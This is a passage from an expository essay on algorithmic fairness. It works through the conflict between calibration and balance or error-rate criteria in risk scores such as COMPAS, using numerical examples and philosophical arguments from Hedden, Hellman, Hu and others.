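imbalance + miscalibration = BS × d,

where BS is the Brier score for the whole population. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

The proof uses covariances. Let G be 1 for members of the first group and 0 for members of the second. Within any set of people, the covariance of G with another quantity equals the gap between the groups' averages multiplied by both groups' shares of the set. Imbalance is therefore the average covariance of S and G among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the average covariance of Y and G among people with the same score. If everyone is divided into sets, the covariance over everyone equals the average covariance within the sets plus the covariance of the sets' averages.

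Sort people by score first. The average outcome at score s is s, so

Cov(Y, G) = miscalibration + Cov(S, G).

Then sort them by outcome. With p for the overall base rate, and x and y for the overall class averages,

Cov(S, G) = imbalance + p(1 − p)(y − x)d.

Finally, Cov(Y, G) is p(1 − p)d. Putting these together gives

imbalance + miscalibration = p(1 − p)d × (1 − (y − x)).

The scores are calibrated for the whole population, so y − x equals the population's skill score, 1 − BS/(p(1 − p)). The right-hand side therefore reduces to BS × d.

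Groups A and B together have 82 positives and 118 negatives, and group A has 50 of each. So d = 50/82 − 50/118 = 0.186, and the budget is 0.16 × 0.186 = 0.0298. Groups A and C, by contrast, are balanced. Their scores are not calibrated overall, but replacing each score with the share of positives at that score in the combined population makes them calibrated. This changes 0.2 to 0.10 and 0.8 to 0.63, and both balance conditions still hold.

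| | Groups A and B | Groups A and C, relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gap among positives | 0.18 × 0.098 = 0.0176 | 0 |
| Weighted gap among negatives | 0.085 × 0.144 = 0.0122 | 0 |
| Weighted miscalibration, low score | 0 | 0.173 × 0.149 = 0.0258 |
| Weighted miscalibration, high score | 0 | 0.492 × 0.086 = 0.0421 |
| Sum | 0.0298 | 0.0679 |
| Brier score × d | 0.16 × 0.186 = 0.0298 | 0.143 × 0.476 = 0.0679 |

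Imbalance accounts for the whole budget between groups A and B, and miscalibration accounts for all of it between groups A and C. The impossibility theorem covers the case where every gap is zero. The budget must then be zero too, so either the Brier score or d is zero, and d is zero only when the base rates are equal.

### What the budget leaves out

The gaps in the identity have signs, so they can cancel. In the example of the two calibrated groups with base rates of 0.5, the first group has scores of 0.2 and 0.8 and the second has scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The first group's average score is 0.16 higher among positives and 0.16 lower among negatives. The weights are equal, so the weighted gaps sum to zero, as they must when base rates are equal, but neither balance condition holds. Miscalibration at high and low scores can cancel in the same way. The budget is therefore better understood as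 a minimum for the sum of the absolute weighted gaps, which may be much larger.

This weakens Elzayn and Goldin's conclusion that accuracy and fairness are complements because better accuracy shrinks the budget. Suppose both groups start with scores of 0.4 and 0.6, and better data lets a developer give one group scores of 0.2 and 0.8. The overall Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.20 and the budget stays at zero, but the gaps in balance for the positive and negative class both rise from zero to 0.16. More accuracy lowers the minimum when base rates differ, but it can still increase the actual gaps, particularly if it benefits only one group.

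The budget also depends on the sizes of the groups. If group A had 1,000 members instead of 100 and group B stayed the same, the budget would fall from 0.030 to 0.010, although nobody's score would change. A small minority can suffer a large gap that adds little to the total. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge both the signs and the weights, and note that a regulator who cares about the largest gap can target it directly.

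### The COMPAS experiments

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on the COMPAS data for Black and white defendants, and on three datasets on income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four types of model without using race, starting with one feature and adding more. They then calibrated each model's scores overall.

The sum of the estimated gaps closely followed the predicted value for all four types of model. This supports the estimates, which relied on sorting scores into 20 bins. The identity itself follows from algebra, so it did not need experimental support. As the models gained features, their errors and the sum of the gaps shrank. The division between miscalibration and imbalance also shifted, and some of the gaps changed sign.

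Their other experiment is more informative because it tested fairness methods used in practice, taken from two popular software libraries, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase another. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which enlarged the budget. Raising the penalty for imbalance in a logistic regression had a similar effect. Imbalance fell, but miscalibration grew and the total rose. When they penalised only the gap among positives in the COMPAS data, the gap among negatives reversed direction.

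The identity also has a version for yes-or-no decisions. In this version, each flagged person's score is the share of positives among flagged people, and everyone else's score is the share of positives among the rest. With ProPublica's counts, the Brier score is 0.226 and the difference d is 0.116, so the budget is 0.0263, which divides as follows.

| Gap (Black minus white defendants) | Size of gap | Contribution |
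|---|---|---|
| Rearrest rate, medium or high score | 0.04 | 0.0038 |
| Rearrest rate, low score | 0.06 | 0.0078 |
| Share of positives with a medium or high score | 0.20 | 0.0062 |
| Share of negatives with a medium or high score | 0.21 | 0.0085 |

The gaps in error rates look far larger than the gaps in rearrest rates, but the latter account for 44% of the budget. One reason is that the labels predict rearrest only moderately well, so moving someone from one label to the other changes their implied risk by 0.30. All four gaps have the same sign, so none offsets another. Merging medium and high scores probably inflates the gap in rearrest rates in the merged category, because a larger share of the Black defendants in it may have had high scores.

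### Outcomes with more than two values

Some scores predict a quantity, such as a patient's future medical costs, instead of a yes-or-no event. Calibration then means that people with a predicted value of s have an average actual value of s, and balance means that people with the same actual value have the same average prediction in both groups. Elzayn and Goldin show that the impossibility theorem does not always hold for these scores.

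In their example, the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The model's only input is whether the outcome is above one half, and it predicts 0.75 if so and 0.25 if not. Group 1 makes up 90% of the people above one half and 10% of those below, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. Everyone with the same outcome gets the same prediction, so balance holds. Among people with the same prediction, both groups have the same average outcome, so calibration holds too. Yet the groups' average outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3, and the predictions are far from perfect.

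This could not happen with only two outcomes, because a score that depended only on the outcome would either reveal it completely or be the same for everyone. With many outcomes, the budget depends on whether the model's average errors line up with the outcome levels at which one group is more common, and improving the mean squared error does not necessarily reduce the budget.

The impossibility returns under two further assumptions. The share of people at each outcome level who belong to one group must either never fall or never rise as the outcome rises, and the average predictions at any two outcome levels must be no further apart than the outcomes themselves. The example breaks the second assumption because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at one half. Many regression models pull their predictions towards the average and may well meet this assumption, so the impossibility probably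 applies more often in practice than the example suggests.

### Keeping calibration and equalising one error

If calibration and both balance conditions can't hold together, a developer might keep calibration and require only one kind of balance. Pleiss and colleagues studied this compromise in 2017. In their framework, the developer can equalise the average score of negatives, the average shortfall of positives, or a weighted sum of the two, with weights that may differ between groups. This includes equalising Brier scores, because a calibrated group's Brier score is (1 − b) times the average score of its negatives, where b is the proportion of positives in the group.

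Their method makes the scores worse for the group with the lower error by replacing the scores of some members, picked at random, with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because the members picked have the same base rate as the rest of the group, and the group's error rises in proportion to the number picked.

Suppose group A's negatives have an average score of 0.32 and its positives 0.68. Group B is calibrated with a base rate of 0.4, and its negatives average 0.24 and its positives 0.64. Giving everyone in group B a score of 0.4 would raise its negatives' average to 0.40. Group A's 0.32 is halfway between 0.24 and 0.40, so the method gives half of group B a score of 0.4. The negatives' averages now match, but group B's positives drop to an average of 0.52, which widens the gap between the groups' positives from 0.04 to 0.16. Group B's Brier score also worsens, from 0.144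 to 0.192.

Choosing more carefully whose information to withhold would not avoid the overall loss. The base rate and the required average determine where the group must be on its line of calibrated scores, so every method that keeps calibration ends at the same point. The only way to avoid the loss is to improve the scores for the other group. Pleiss and colleagues also prove that equalising two kinds of error while keeping calibration requires perfect prediction, which extends the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues to weighted sums.

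Sometimes even one equality is impossible, because replacing scores can't raise the average score of a group's negatives above the group's base rate. Groups A and B are exactly at this limit. Matching the average score of 0.32 for group A's negatives would require giving everyone in group B a score of 0.32, which is group B's base rate.

Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets.

| Prediction | Groups | Error to equalise | Result |
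|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Women and men | Shortfall of positives | Possible, but the gap among negatives grew |
| Heart condition | Middle-aged and older adults | Weighted sum, with false negatives counting three times as much | Possible with little change |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Black and white defendants | Average score of negatives | Impossible without better scores for Black defendants |

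The heart example worked because the two groups had almost the same weighted error to begin with. For the same approach to work for COMPAS, white defendants' scores would have had to be less informative than giving each of them the base rate. In ProPublica's data, the base rate is 39% for white defendants and 51% for Black defendants. The negatives among Black defendants would need an average score no higher than the white base rate. With calibrated scores, that requires a Brier score of about 0.19 or lower for Black defendants, while giving each of them their group's base rate would result in 0.25.

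Pleiss and colleagues conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened form of both. They also object to the method because few people would accept a court or hospital randomly discarding what it knows about someone. For COMPAS, they recommend collecting more data or better features to improve predictions for Black defendants. This seems the most sensible response where possible, because it reduces errors instead of spreading them across groups.

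### Approximate fairness

Nobody needs two rates to agree to the last decimal place, so it matters how quickly the conflict eases when small gaps are acceptable. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem. If calibration and both balance conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε) or the positives in each group average at least 1 − f(ε), where

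f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

With a tolerance of 1%, f is about 0.105, so groups whose base rates differ by more than 10.5 percentage points need nearly perfect prediction. With a tolerance of 5%, f is about 0.32, and most real groups have base rates closer than that, so the theorem rules out very little.

For exactly calibrated scores, the formulas give a sharper answer. If both groups have the same skill score k, the gap among positives and the gap among negatives are both equal to

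(b₁ − b₂)(1 − k).

Changing one group's skill score from there reduces one gap and increases the other. With base rates 10 points apart and a skill score of 0.36, as in group A, the gaps are 6.4 points. In ProPublica's data, where base rates differ by 12 points, reducing both gaps to 5 points would require a skill score of about 0.59. So scores can be nearly balanced when base rates differ modestly and predictions are good, but reoffending is hard to predict well.

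Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more optimistic. They study yes-or-no decisions and ask how often false positive rates, false negative rates and a third measure can all agree within a tolerance γ. When the third measure is overall accuracy, they derive the share of all combinations of error rates that qualify. For a difference D between the base rates, it is

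4γ/D − 4γ²/D².

With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, this is 75%. The version that uses accuracy had no impossibility to relax, because groups with different base rates can match on accuracy and both error rates whenever the false positive rate equals the false negative rate. For example, groups A and C have base rates of 0.5 and 0.1, but their false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracies are exactly equal at a threshold of 0.5.

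The conflict appears when the third measure is positive predictive value. Bell and colleagues counted the solutions in this case on a grid of possible values. Raising the tolerance from zero to 10 points increased the number of solutions from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many solutions when the base rates were less than 20 points apart, especially when both were near 50%.

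Group A has a base rate of 0.5, false positive and false negative rates of 0.20, and a positive predictive value of 0.80. A group with a base rate of 0.4 could have a false positive rate of 0.17, a false negative rate of 0.22 and a positive predictive value of 0.75, all within 5 points of group A's. Group B's base rate is 0.32. Even if both its error rates were 0.15, the lowest the tolerance allows, its positive predictive value would be only 0.73. In this example, the 5-point tolerance therefore allows base rates to differ by 10 points but not by 18.

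Bell and colleagues then tested five real datasets, covering school exams, student performance, loans, diabetes, and US census questions such as employment and travel time. For all but three of 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race, they found a set of people to select that met all three constraints. The failures included a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students. They succeeded with travel time by race when they selected between 5% and 55% of people, although base rates ranged from 49% to 69%.

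These results are weaker evidence than they may appear. The program selected people using their known outcomes, so the results show that a suitable selection exists, but not that a model could find it from the information available beforehand. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such models is the next step. Some of the successes also come from selecting very few people. For diabetes, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, a solution existed only when the program selected 5% to 10% of patients. At 5%, with at most 70% of the selections correct, it would miss about 94% of the patients with diabetes. Similar false negative rates are easy to achieve, and offer little reassurance, when the selection misses nearly everyone with the condition in both groups.

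## Why calibration criteria are used alongside error-rate criteria

When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can satisfy calibration within groups and both balance conditions. How much it matters that a condition fails depends on the reason for wanting it. The usual argument for calibration concerns the people who use scores to make decisions, while the usual argument for balance and equal error rates concerns the people who are scored and live with the consequences. Several philosophers and statisticians think only the argument for calibration succeeds.

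### Why a score should mean the same for everyone

The argument for calibration has three premises:

1. A decision-maker should treat people with the same risk in the same way, whatever their group.
2. The decision-maker sees people's scores but not their risks.
3. If equal scores go with different risks in different groups, treating equal scores alike means treating unequal risks alike. To avoid that, the decision-maker has to read the same score differently for each group.

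It follows that equal scores should go with equal risks in every group. Strictly, this supports only sufficiency. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, suggests that calibration within groups combines this fairness condition with a separate accuracy requirement, under which 80% of the people who score 0.8 should have the predicted outcome.

Calibration within groups sometimes requires using group membership. Among people with similar criminal records, women usually pose a lower risk of future violence than men, so a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, report that some jurisdictions, such as Wisconsin, have adopted gender-specific tools for this reason. Someone who thinks that fairness requires both calibration and blindness to group membership may have to give up one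 of them, and Hedden would give up blindness.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman objects that calibration concerns belief, while fairness usually concerns action. In one example from Hellman (2020), *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby who was in a house with a bat. The baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, but the disease is fatal without early treatment. In another, a juror who is 75% sure that the defendant punched someone should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. The right action depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on the probabilities.

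Calibration alone cannot make decisions fair, but it still matters for decisions. A court that has weighed the consequences and chosen a threshold of 0.5 applies the same standard to two groups only if a score of 0.5 corresponds to the same risk in both.

### Coarse scores

A more damaging objection is that a calibrated score can disadvantage a group by ignoring relevant information. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, an illegal practice in banking. A bank that wanted to lend less to minority applicants could score everyone by neighbourhood and ignore income and credit history. If minority and other applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are still calibrated.

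In the following made-up example, a positive outcome is a default, and the bank lends to anyone with a score below 0.2. In the safer neighbourhood, every applicant has a 10% risk of default. In the riskier one, half of each group's applicants have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, for an average of 30%. The bank could distinguish these two halves by using income and credit history.

| | Minority applicants | Majority applicants |
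|---|---|---|
| Living in the safer neighbourhood | 20 | 80 |
| Living in the riskier neighbourhood | 80 | 20 |
| Loans with neighbourhood scores | 20 | 80 |
| Loans with individual scores | 60 | 90 |
| Average neighbourhood score of people who would repay | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Average individual score of people who would repay | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Brier score, neighbourhood scores | 0.186 | 0.114 |
| Brier score, individual scores | 0.154 | 0.106 |

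Both kinds of score are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but under the neighbourhood scores, 40 minority applicants and 10 majority applicants are refused a loan that their own records would have justified. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that an inexperienced developer could cause the same harm by leaving an important predictor out of the model.

Defenders of calibration usually claim only that it is necessary for fairness, and Hedden thinks it is probably not sufficient. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* denies that it is necessary, because people do not treat a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and algorithms should not face a different standard. The comparison is not very persuasive. Interviewers rarely state probabilities, so people don't find out when interviewers' ratings mean different things for different applicants, and they might well object if they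 did.

### The reference-class objection

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the idea that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for people in different groups. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups but not others.

Hu imagines eight equally large sets of people, one for each combination of two races, two ages and two sexes, all with a score of 8. The share of positives is 80% for both races and both ages, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the share is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8, therefore has an 80% chance of a positive outcome if she is grouped by race or age, but a 67.5% chance if she is grouped by sex.

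| People with a score of 8 who are | Share positive |
|---|---|
| White | 80% |
| Aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women | 65% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A person belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and it is unclear which frequency is the person's own probability. A judge can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score of 8 only if race is the right class for Emily. A developer cannot solve this by calibrating for every possible group, because one of those groups consists of exactly the people about whom the score is wrong, so only a perfect predictor would be calibrated for all of them. Calibrating for a large collection of overlapping groups improves predictions, but in Hu's view it does not solve the problem.

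Hu considers two replies. The first is that calibration guarantees only that scores mean the same thing for groups on average. Hu answers that this is "cold comfort" to the individuals who receive the scores. The second, which draws on Hedden, is that miscalibration by race treats people unfairly because of their race, even if it leaves other unfairness untouched. Hu answers that a judge who acts on a score alone isn't treating anyone as a member of one group rather than another.

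The objection defeats the claim that calibration by race fixes what a score means for each person, but it doesn't defeat a more modest argument. If equal scores go with different rearrest rates by race, a judge who knows a defendant's race and score has a reason to read the score differently by race. Calibration by race removes that reason, whatever Emily's true probability is. Someone still has to choose which groups to check on the basis of history and law, since statistics alone can't establish which groups matter. Hu leaves room for justifications of calibration that don't depend on scores having the same meaning.

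The same difficulty affects rivals to calibration. Hu discusses the philosopher Benjamin Eva, who thinks that a difference between two groups' average scores should match the difference between their base rates. In Eva's example, an algorithm scores drivers with good credit at 5% and drivers with bad credit at 10%. Among old drivers, the true rates are 2.5% and 5%. Among young drivers, the rate is 3.75% whatever their credit. Relative to the other group, the 5% score is too harsh on old drivers and the 10% score is too harsh on young drivers. Both groups have the same average score and the same base rate, so Eva considers the algorithm fair to both.

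Hu disagrees, because the algorithm sorts young drivers by something that has no bearing on their risk. A young driver with bad credit benefits little from other young drivers being undercharged. Eva's condition would not avoid the impossibility theorem either, since the theorem requires only that average scores differ from the base rate by the same amount in each group.

### Why people with the same outcome should fare equally well

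The argument for balance and equal error rates starts from the person who receives the score. For bail, it runs as follows:

1. Detaining someone who would not have reoffended harms a person who has done nothing to warrant it.
2. A higher score makes detention more likely.
3. If people who would not reoffend have higher scores in one group than in another, that group's members bear more of this harm.
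4. Nobody should bear more of this harm because of their group.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the third premise to the fourth. A group can have a higher error rate without membership raising anyone's risk. The philosopher Robert Long, whom Hu quotes, argues that people whom an algorithm wrongly flags can complain about the error, but that a gap in false positive rates does not show that their group membership exposed them to it.

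Hedden's coin case is designed to separate calibration criteria from error-rate criteria. Each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their score and flags everyone with a score above 0.5. In the version with specific numbers, the proportion of coins with each label that land heads exactly matches the label.

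| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People and labels | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Average score, heads | (9 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.125)/10 = 0.69 | (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4)/10 = 0.52 |
| Average score, tails | (3 × 0.75 + 7 × 0.125)/10 = 0.31 | (4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.4)/10 = 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 0.30 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
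| False negative rate | 1/10 = 0.10 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Brier score | 3.125/20 = 0.156 | 4.8/20 = 0.24 |

The gaps arise because the coins in Room 2 are harder to predict, not because of base rates, which are equal. A person in Room 2 with a coin labelled 0.6 would have had the same score in Room 1, and no predictor could do better with these coins. Hedden concludes that the predictor is perfectly fair and that no criterion it violates is necessary for fairness. This rules out both balance conditions, equal error rates, equal overall accuracy and equal positive predictive value, which Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, only calibration within groups is not ruled out. The same reasoning rules out Brier score parity.

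Hedden argues that payoffs could depend on the coin predictor's scores without making it unfair to either room. This answers a possible objection that a prediction about a coin cannot be unfair because nothing depends on it. The coins aren't essential either. If any calibrated algorithm predicts people's behaviour and those people are assigned to two rooms at random, the measures can still differ between the rooms.

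The case is a convincing counterexample to the claim that balance is strictly necessary, but it is less useful for interpreting real gaps. If thousands of people were assigned to two rooms by chance, the rooms would almost certainly have nearly the same mix of risks, and the gaps would nearly vanish. A large gap between two large groups therefore means that group membership is connected to risk, to the information available or to the way the model uses that information. Critics of an algorithm want to know which of these connections explains the gap.

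### Error rates under a single rule

Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that groups with different distributions of risk will generally have different error rates, even if an algorithm measures everyone's risk correctly and a court uses one threshold for everyone. This is because error rates depend on people far from the threshold as well as on those near it. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality.

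Suppose group A has 50 negatives, 10 of whom score above the threshold of 0.5. The police then arrest 50 more members of the group almost at random, each with a 2% risk and a score of 0.02, and one of them turns out positive. The group now has 99 negatives, with the same 10 above the threshold. Its false positive rate falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and the average score of its negatives falls from 0.32 to 0.17, below group B's 0.24. Both measures now look better for group A, although the only change is that the police arrested 50 more people, 49 of whom would not have reoffended.

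Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everyone. Equalising error rates often requires treating some low-risk members of one group as high-risk, and some high-risk members of the other as low-risk. They accept exceptions, such as a bank using different lending standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, but the bank's aim would not be to equalise error rates.

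*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a later version of their paper, judges fairness criteria by their consequences. In one of its examples, a college wants a class that is both academically prepared and diverse. Several popular criteria would lead the college to admit a class that is less prepared and less diverse than one it could have chosen by pursuing those goals directly. One criterion would require it to admit every applicant with the same probability. The argument applies to real policy proposals, such as a 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, that sought to require equal error rates from pretrial risk tools.

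Judging by consequences is most convincing in medicine. If a blood test for diabetes is worthwhile for anyone above some level of risk, denying it to a patient above that level to equalise false positive rates helps nobody. Judging by consequences is less decisive for bail, because detention harms one person and benefits others. Somebody has to decide how to distribute that harm, and accurate risk estimates are not enough to make that decision.

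### Replies to the coin case

Although Hellman wrote before Hedden, she offers a substantive answer to his argument. Her preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. If a society thinks it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer, it has chosen a balance between two kinds of mistake, and it should apply the same balance to every race.

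In one example, positive results from a disease test are about equally reliable for two groups, with 60 of 80 correct for Greens and 16 of 21 for Blues. But the false positive rate is 59% (20/34) for Greens and 8% (5/62) for Blues, while the false negative rate is 9% (6/66) for Greens and 58% (22/38) for Blues. It looks as if somebody considers false positives less serious for Greens than for Blues. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

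Hellman concedes that the appearance is misleading, because different distributions of risk produce different ratios even if the balance of costs is the same. The coin case has this feature too, with ratios of 3 and 1. She therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason for suspicion rather than as unfairness in themselves, and gives two grounds for suspicion that coins cannot provide:

- The recorded outcomes may be biased. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates is an artefact of policing.
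- Even accurate data may compound an earlier injustice. If Black defendants were more likely to attend bad schools and leave early, and leaving school early predicts reoffending, the algorithm turns past mistreatment into a reason for harsher treatment now.

Hedden allows that a violation of balance can be evidence of unfairness, so the two positions differ mainly over what to call unfair. He holds that unjust schools make society unfair, but not the predictor itself, and that the remedy may be reparations, criminal justice reform or different thresholds for different groups, rather than a change to the predictor. He compares this to a city that introduces congestion charges and cuts taxes for low earners, instead of designing a complicated charge to fix both traffic and inequality. But he recognises that a company designing an algorithm usually cannot change the tax code, and that modifying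 even a fair predictor may then be right.

Other critics reply that people are not coins, a phrase from the title of Hertweck's 2023 summary of a joint paper with Eleonora Viganò and colleagues. They argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes that coin, while a judge usually learns from a risk score how other people with similar records behaved. This difference matters because somebody chose which records to collect and which similarities to count. In the coin case, there is only one relevant fact about each person, and everyone agrees what it is. Hu similarly objects to the whole style of argument, because examples with one or two features per person leave out the choices that make real scores contentious.

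These arguments do not show that balance is necessary for fairness, but they support reporting the gaps in balance between groups, because outside a thought experiment nobody knows in advance that the predictor is fair.

### Equal accuracy

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, consider a risk model fair if it is about equally useful in every group for its purpose, which is to predict people's true risks. They call this usefulness "epistemic value" and divide it into calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell positives from negatives. They suggest measuring discrimination with the AUC or a related statistic. A model that gives everyone their group's base rate is calibrated but doesn't discriminate, while a model that scores every negative just below 0.5 and every positive just above it discriminates but isn't calibrated.

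Unlike calibration and balance, these two requirements are compatible when base rates differ. Group M, a mirror image of group B, shows how.

| | Group B | Group M |
|---|---|---|
| People scored 0.2 and 0.8 | 80 and 20 | 20 and 80 |
| Base rate | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Average score of negatives | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Average score of positives | 0.50 | 0.76 |
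| False positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The model has the same epistemic value for both groups, but half of group M's negatives are above the threshold, compared with 6% of group B's. Petersen and colleagues would accept the scores, since they reject separation as a requirement for risk models, but not necessarily the decisions, which they treat separately. They warn that when people compete for scarce resources, such as hospital treatment, selecting them by a fair score can still be unfair. They consider a condition that each group's share of the people selected should match its share of the positives. Groups A and B don't meet this condition, because group B has 32 of the 82 positives (39%) but only 20 of the 70 people with a score of 0.8 (29%).

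The coin predictor fails the test of equal epistemic value, because its AUC is 0.80 in Room 1 and 0.60 in Room 2. So either reading the labels is unfair to Room 2, or unequal epistemic value is not always unfair. The second seems more plausible, because if nothing more can be known about Room 2's coins, making the predictions equally good would require withholding information about Room 1.

Hellman's discussion of an exam raises another doubt about equal accuracy. Suppose a test measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's, and the mistakes are good grades for men who know little. Well-prepared men lose the chance to stand out, but so do well-prepared women, because an employer who sees only grades cannot tell them apart from the lucky men. In Hellman's view, fairness between the sexes depends more on the direction of the mistakes than on their number. Equal accuracy does not take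 their direction into account.

The Brier score is a natural measure of epistemic value if that means how close a model's scores are to the truth, for the same reasons that lead philosophers to use it for degrees of belief. It is a poor measure if epistemic value means how much people learn from the model. When a model assigns everyone their group's base rate, users learn equally little about individuals in every group, but the Brier score varies with the base rate. Petersen and colleagues reject the Brier score as a pure measure of either calibration or discrimination because it mixes the two. Hedden mentioned a criterion based on it in a footnote and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet defended it.

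The conflict between calibration and balance also arises in everyday trust, not only in software or in decisions about punishment and money. In *On the Possibility of Testimonial Justice* (2020), Rush Stewart and Michael Nielsen treat how far a listener believes a speaker as the score, and whether the speaker is telling the truth as the outcome. Calibration then means, for example, that 80% of the statements given a credibility of 0.8 are true in every group. Balance means that truthful speakers get the same average credibility in every group. Both seem to be part of giving people the credit they deserve, but they conflict whenever groups differ in how often their statements are true and the listener is imperfect. Stewart and Nielsen conclude that no workable account of testimonial justice can require all of these conditions.

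### What each test can detect

Using both kinds of criteria is justified if each can reveal problems that the other would miss, even if they are not both necessary for fairness.

| Example | Calibration within groups | Balance | Problem with the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups A and C | Fails | Holds | The score overstates group C's risk |
| Neighbourhood credit scores | Holds | Fails | The score ignores income and credit history |
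| Coins and rooms | Holds | Fails | None |
| Arrest records that exaggerate one group's crime | Can hold | Can hold | The recorded outcome is wrong |

A failure of calibration is usually a defect that a developer can often correct by relabelling the scores. A failure of balance is more like a symptom of something else, such as missing information, different base rates, or a group whose outcomes are hard to predict, and finding the cause takes further work. For the neighbourhood scores, the gap among people who would repay is 0.12. Adding income and credit history reduces it to 0.08, which suggests that missing information caused about a third of the gap and different risks caused the rest.

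Calibration and error-rate tests can both mislead when they rely on arrest records, because both treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a partial remedy in which the model predicts arrests for violent offences instead of all arrests, since researchers think policing distorts those records less.

### Calibrated scores, equal errors in decisions

The two criteria can also be applied at different stages. Reich and Vijaykumar require the scores to be calibrated and the decisions to have equal error rates across groups. If a false positive is k times as bad as a false negative, a decision-maker who trusts the scores will flag everyone with a score of at least k/(k + 1), whatever their group. The developer therefore has to design calibrated scores that produce equal error rates at this threshold.

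This is possible even for groups A and B. Suppose each has 1,000 people, and false positives and false negatives are equally bad, so the threshold is 0.5. The developer can move some randomly chosen people across the threshold, then set everyone's score to the share of positives on their side.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 338 | 265 |
| Positives among them | 270 | 173 |
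| Score of flagged people | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Score of everyone else | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 68/500 = 0.14 | 92/680 = 0.14 |
| False negative rate | 230/500 = 0.46 | 147/320 = 0.46 |

The scores are calibrated and the error rates are equal, but mistakes rise from 400 to 537. No other way of equalising both error rates with this information would produce fewer. In group A, 162 people with an 80% risk now fall below the threshold, and in group B, 65 people with a 20% risk now fall above it. Corbett-Davies and Goel warned about this outcome, and calibration does not prevent it, since these scores were calibrated by discarding information. Balance also gets worse, as the gap between the two groups' average scores for negatives grows from 0.08 to 0.15, although their false positive rates now match.

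Reich and Vijaykumar show that more informative data always makes it easier to combine calibrated scores with equal error rates, although a threshold close to 0 or 1 leaves little room to do so. They report that their method can remove the error-rate gap in COMPAS classifications while keeping the scores calibrated. In a lending example, the method gave the lender more profit than leaving out sensitive features did, and gave creditworthy people a better chance of a loan. They acknowledge that a flag still carries different information in each group, as with the values of 0.80 and 0.65 in the example here.

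A simpler alternative is to keep accurate scores unchanged and use a different threshold for each group. This makes the trade-off visible, because the court openly requires more evidence of risk from one group than from the other. Hiding the same choice inside calibrated scores seems worse, even if the decisions are identical.

### Weighing the criteria in law

Explicit group thresholds face a legal obstacle in the United States. Courts treat government decisions based explicitly on race as suspect, although they have allowed some for compelling reasons. Hellman argues that developers overestimate this obstacle when race is used as an input to the model. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants, and an algorithm given race as an input could use housing only for the group where it is informative. Hellman thinks such uses may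 well be lawful, and that better accuracy is the most promising way to narrow the gaps in error rates.

Disparate impact law, which covers areas such as employment and housing, combines the two concerns differently. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black employees and had little relation to job performance, so it was unlawful whatever the company's motive. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the job. A gap in outcomes therefore needs a justification, which can be evidence that the requirement predicts performance. This resembles using balance as a warning and accuracy as part of the answer, though the law does not require equal error rates or calibration as such.

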